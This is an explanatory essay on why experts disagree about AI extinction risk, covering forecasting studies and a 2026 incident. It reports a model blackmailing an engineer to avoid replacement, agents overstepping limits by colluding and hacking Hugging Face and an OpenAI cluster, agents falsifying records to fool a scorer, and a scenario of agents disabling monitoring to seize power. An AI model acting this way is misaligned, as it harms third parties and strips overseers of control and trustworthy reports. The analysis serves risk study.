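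AI researchers know more about AI than about how governments respond to danger or how societies recover. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future depend heavily on non-technical assumptions, for example about how technology develops over the long term. They note that Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed".

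The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument can narrow the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' predictions. In its 2022 tournament, the two groups debated for months. Afterwards, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and their tournament forecasts give some reason to doubt them on AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that they had given an average probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that AI then achieved. The specialists had also underestimated progress. But a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves may still be right about how dangerous it is.

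In 2024 the institute published a closer study of 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, which it summarises in Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group were all specialists, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Their median estimates were:

| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
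| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The estimates to 2100 differ by a factor of more than 150, but the estimates over a thousand years are close, partly because the longer question also covers a broader set of bad outcomes. The sceptics mostly doubted that anything as extreme as extinction would happen this century, but they weren't confident that AI would turn out well.

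The two groups understood each other's arguments and expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. They differed more about the decades after that, and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon be gone, while the worried group thought the same of the claim that people would stay safe alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. The argument about survival suggests that the sceptics were relying too heavily on the human past, because that past contains no such machines, but it doesn't show that the worried group's 20 percent is correct.

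Neither group moved far towards the other's view, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the limits of such debates. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

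The 2024 study also used a narrower definition of catastrophe than AI Impacts did. Its question about the period to 2100 covered only extinction or an extreme collapse, such as a population below one million for a million years, and left out permanent disempowerment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some of the evidence behind experts' opinions now comes from the behaviour of AI systems, and in 2025 this evidence came largely from staged tests. In May of that year, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even though its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the result shows that the model could behave this way but not that it often would.

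In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

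OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster.

The agents' motive was to pass the test. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon found out how to get the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

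Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. One paused because the task didn't authorise it to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission to continue. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined the attack. Some refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

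Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined. These entries were meant to fool the scorer, and all of them appeared to be small experiments. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. A security alert set off an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

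CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI judged this a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had communicated without permission and probed for forbidden information more often as training went on. Training had also rewarded some of the probing. This supports one of the pessimists' premises, that rewarding success can produce behaviour nobody wanted.

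The incident also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust control more than alignment. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later tested agents with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. It also found that its existing monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own findings, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. A proportional cut in the number of attackers would have left seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

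The break-in was unusually large, but it isn't the only case of agents misbehaving. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the times they did as asked.

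### From a break-in to a permanent loss

Evidence that AI systems can act against instructions supports only part of a forecast of catastrophe:

| What the forecast requires | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems knowingly exceed their instructions | Hundreds did |
| They work together to gain access and resources | They did, on a large scale |
| They pursue goals beyond their task | Most wanted a better score, though some sacrificed their own task to help the group |
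| They hide from people | They rarely tried |
| People can't stop them | People stopped them, but late |
| The damage is global and permanent | It was neither |

The last requirement is very hard to meet. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and much of the attack faded once many of their runs ended.

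METR can't say whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Both questions matter a great deal for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a much more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks AI agents will probably be able to run secretly and persistently inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then disable the monitoring meant to catch them and recruit newer models as the company hands over more of its work. By the time governments and armies depended on those models, the agents might be able to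 seize power. She adds that future agents may hide better, so people might not get another warning this clear.

Her argument is a good reason not to take much comfort from people having stopped the July agents, since the agents were hardly trying to evade them. But being halfway to a takeover doesn't imply a 50 percent chance of one, because the remaining steps may be harder, and the July incident tested few of them. A commenter on her post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on computers without internet access. A company that had learned from July could do that for its most dangerous tests, though it couldn't disconnect agents whose work requires the internet.

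Carlsmith's original figures show roughly how far such evidence should move an estimate. He gave a 40 percent probability to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use. If the Hugging Face incident persuaded someone to raise this to 60 percent and keep his other numbers, the total risk would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. If she became certain of the premise, the total would still be only 12.8 percent. To go much higher, she would need evidence that such failures could spread across the world and that people could not reverse them. A break-in that people ended within two weeks is very little evidence of either.
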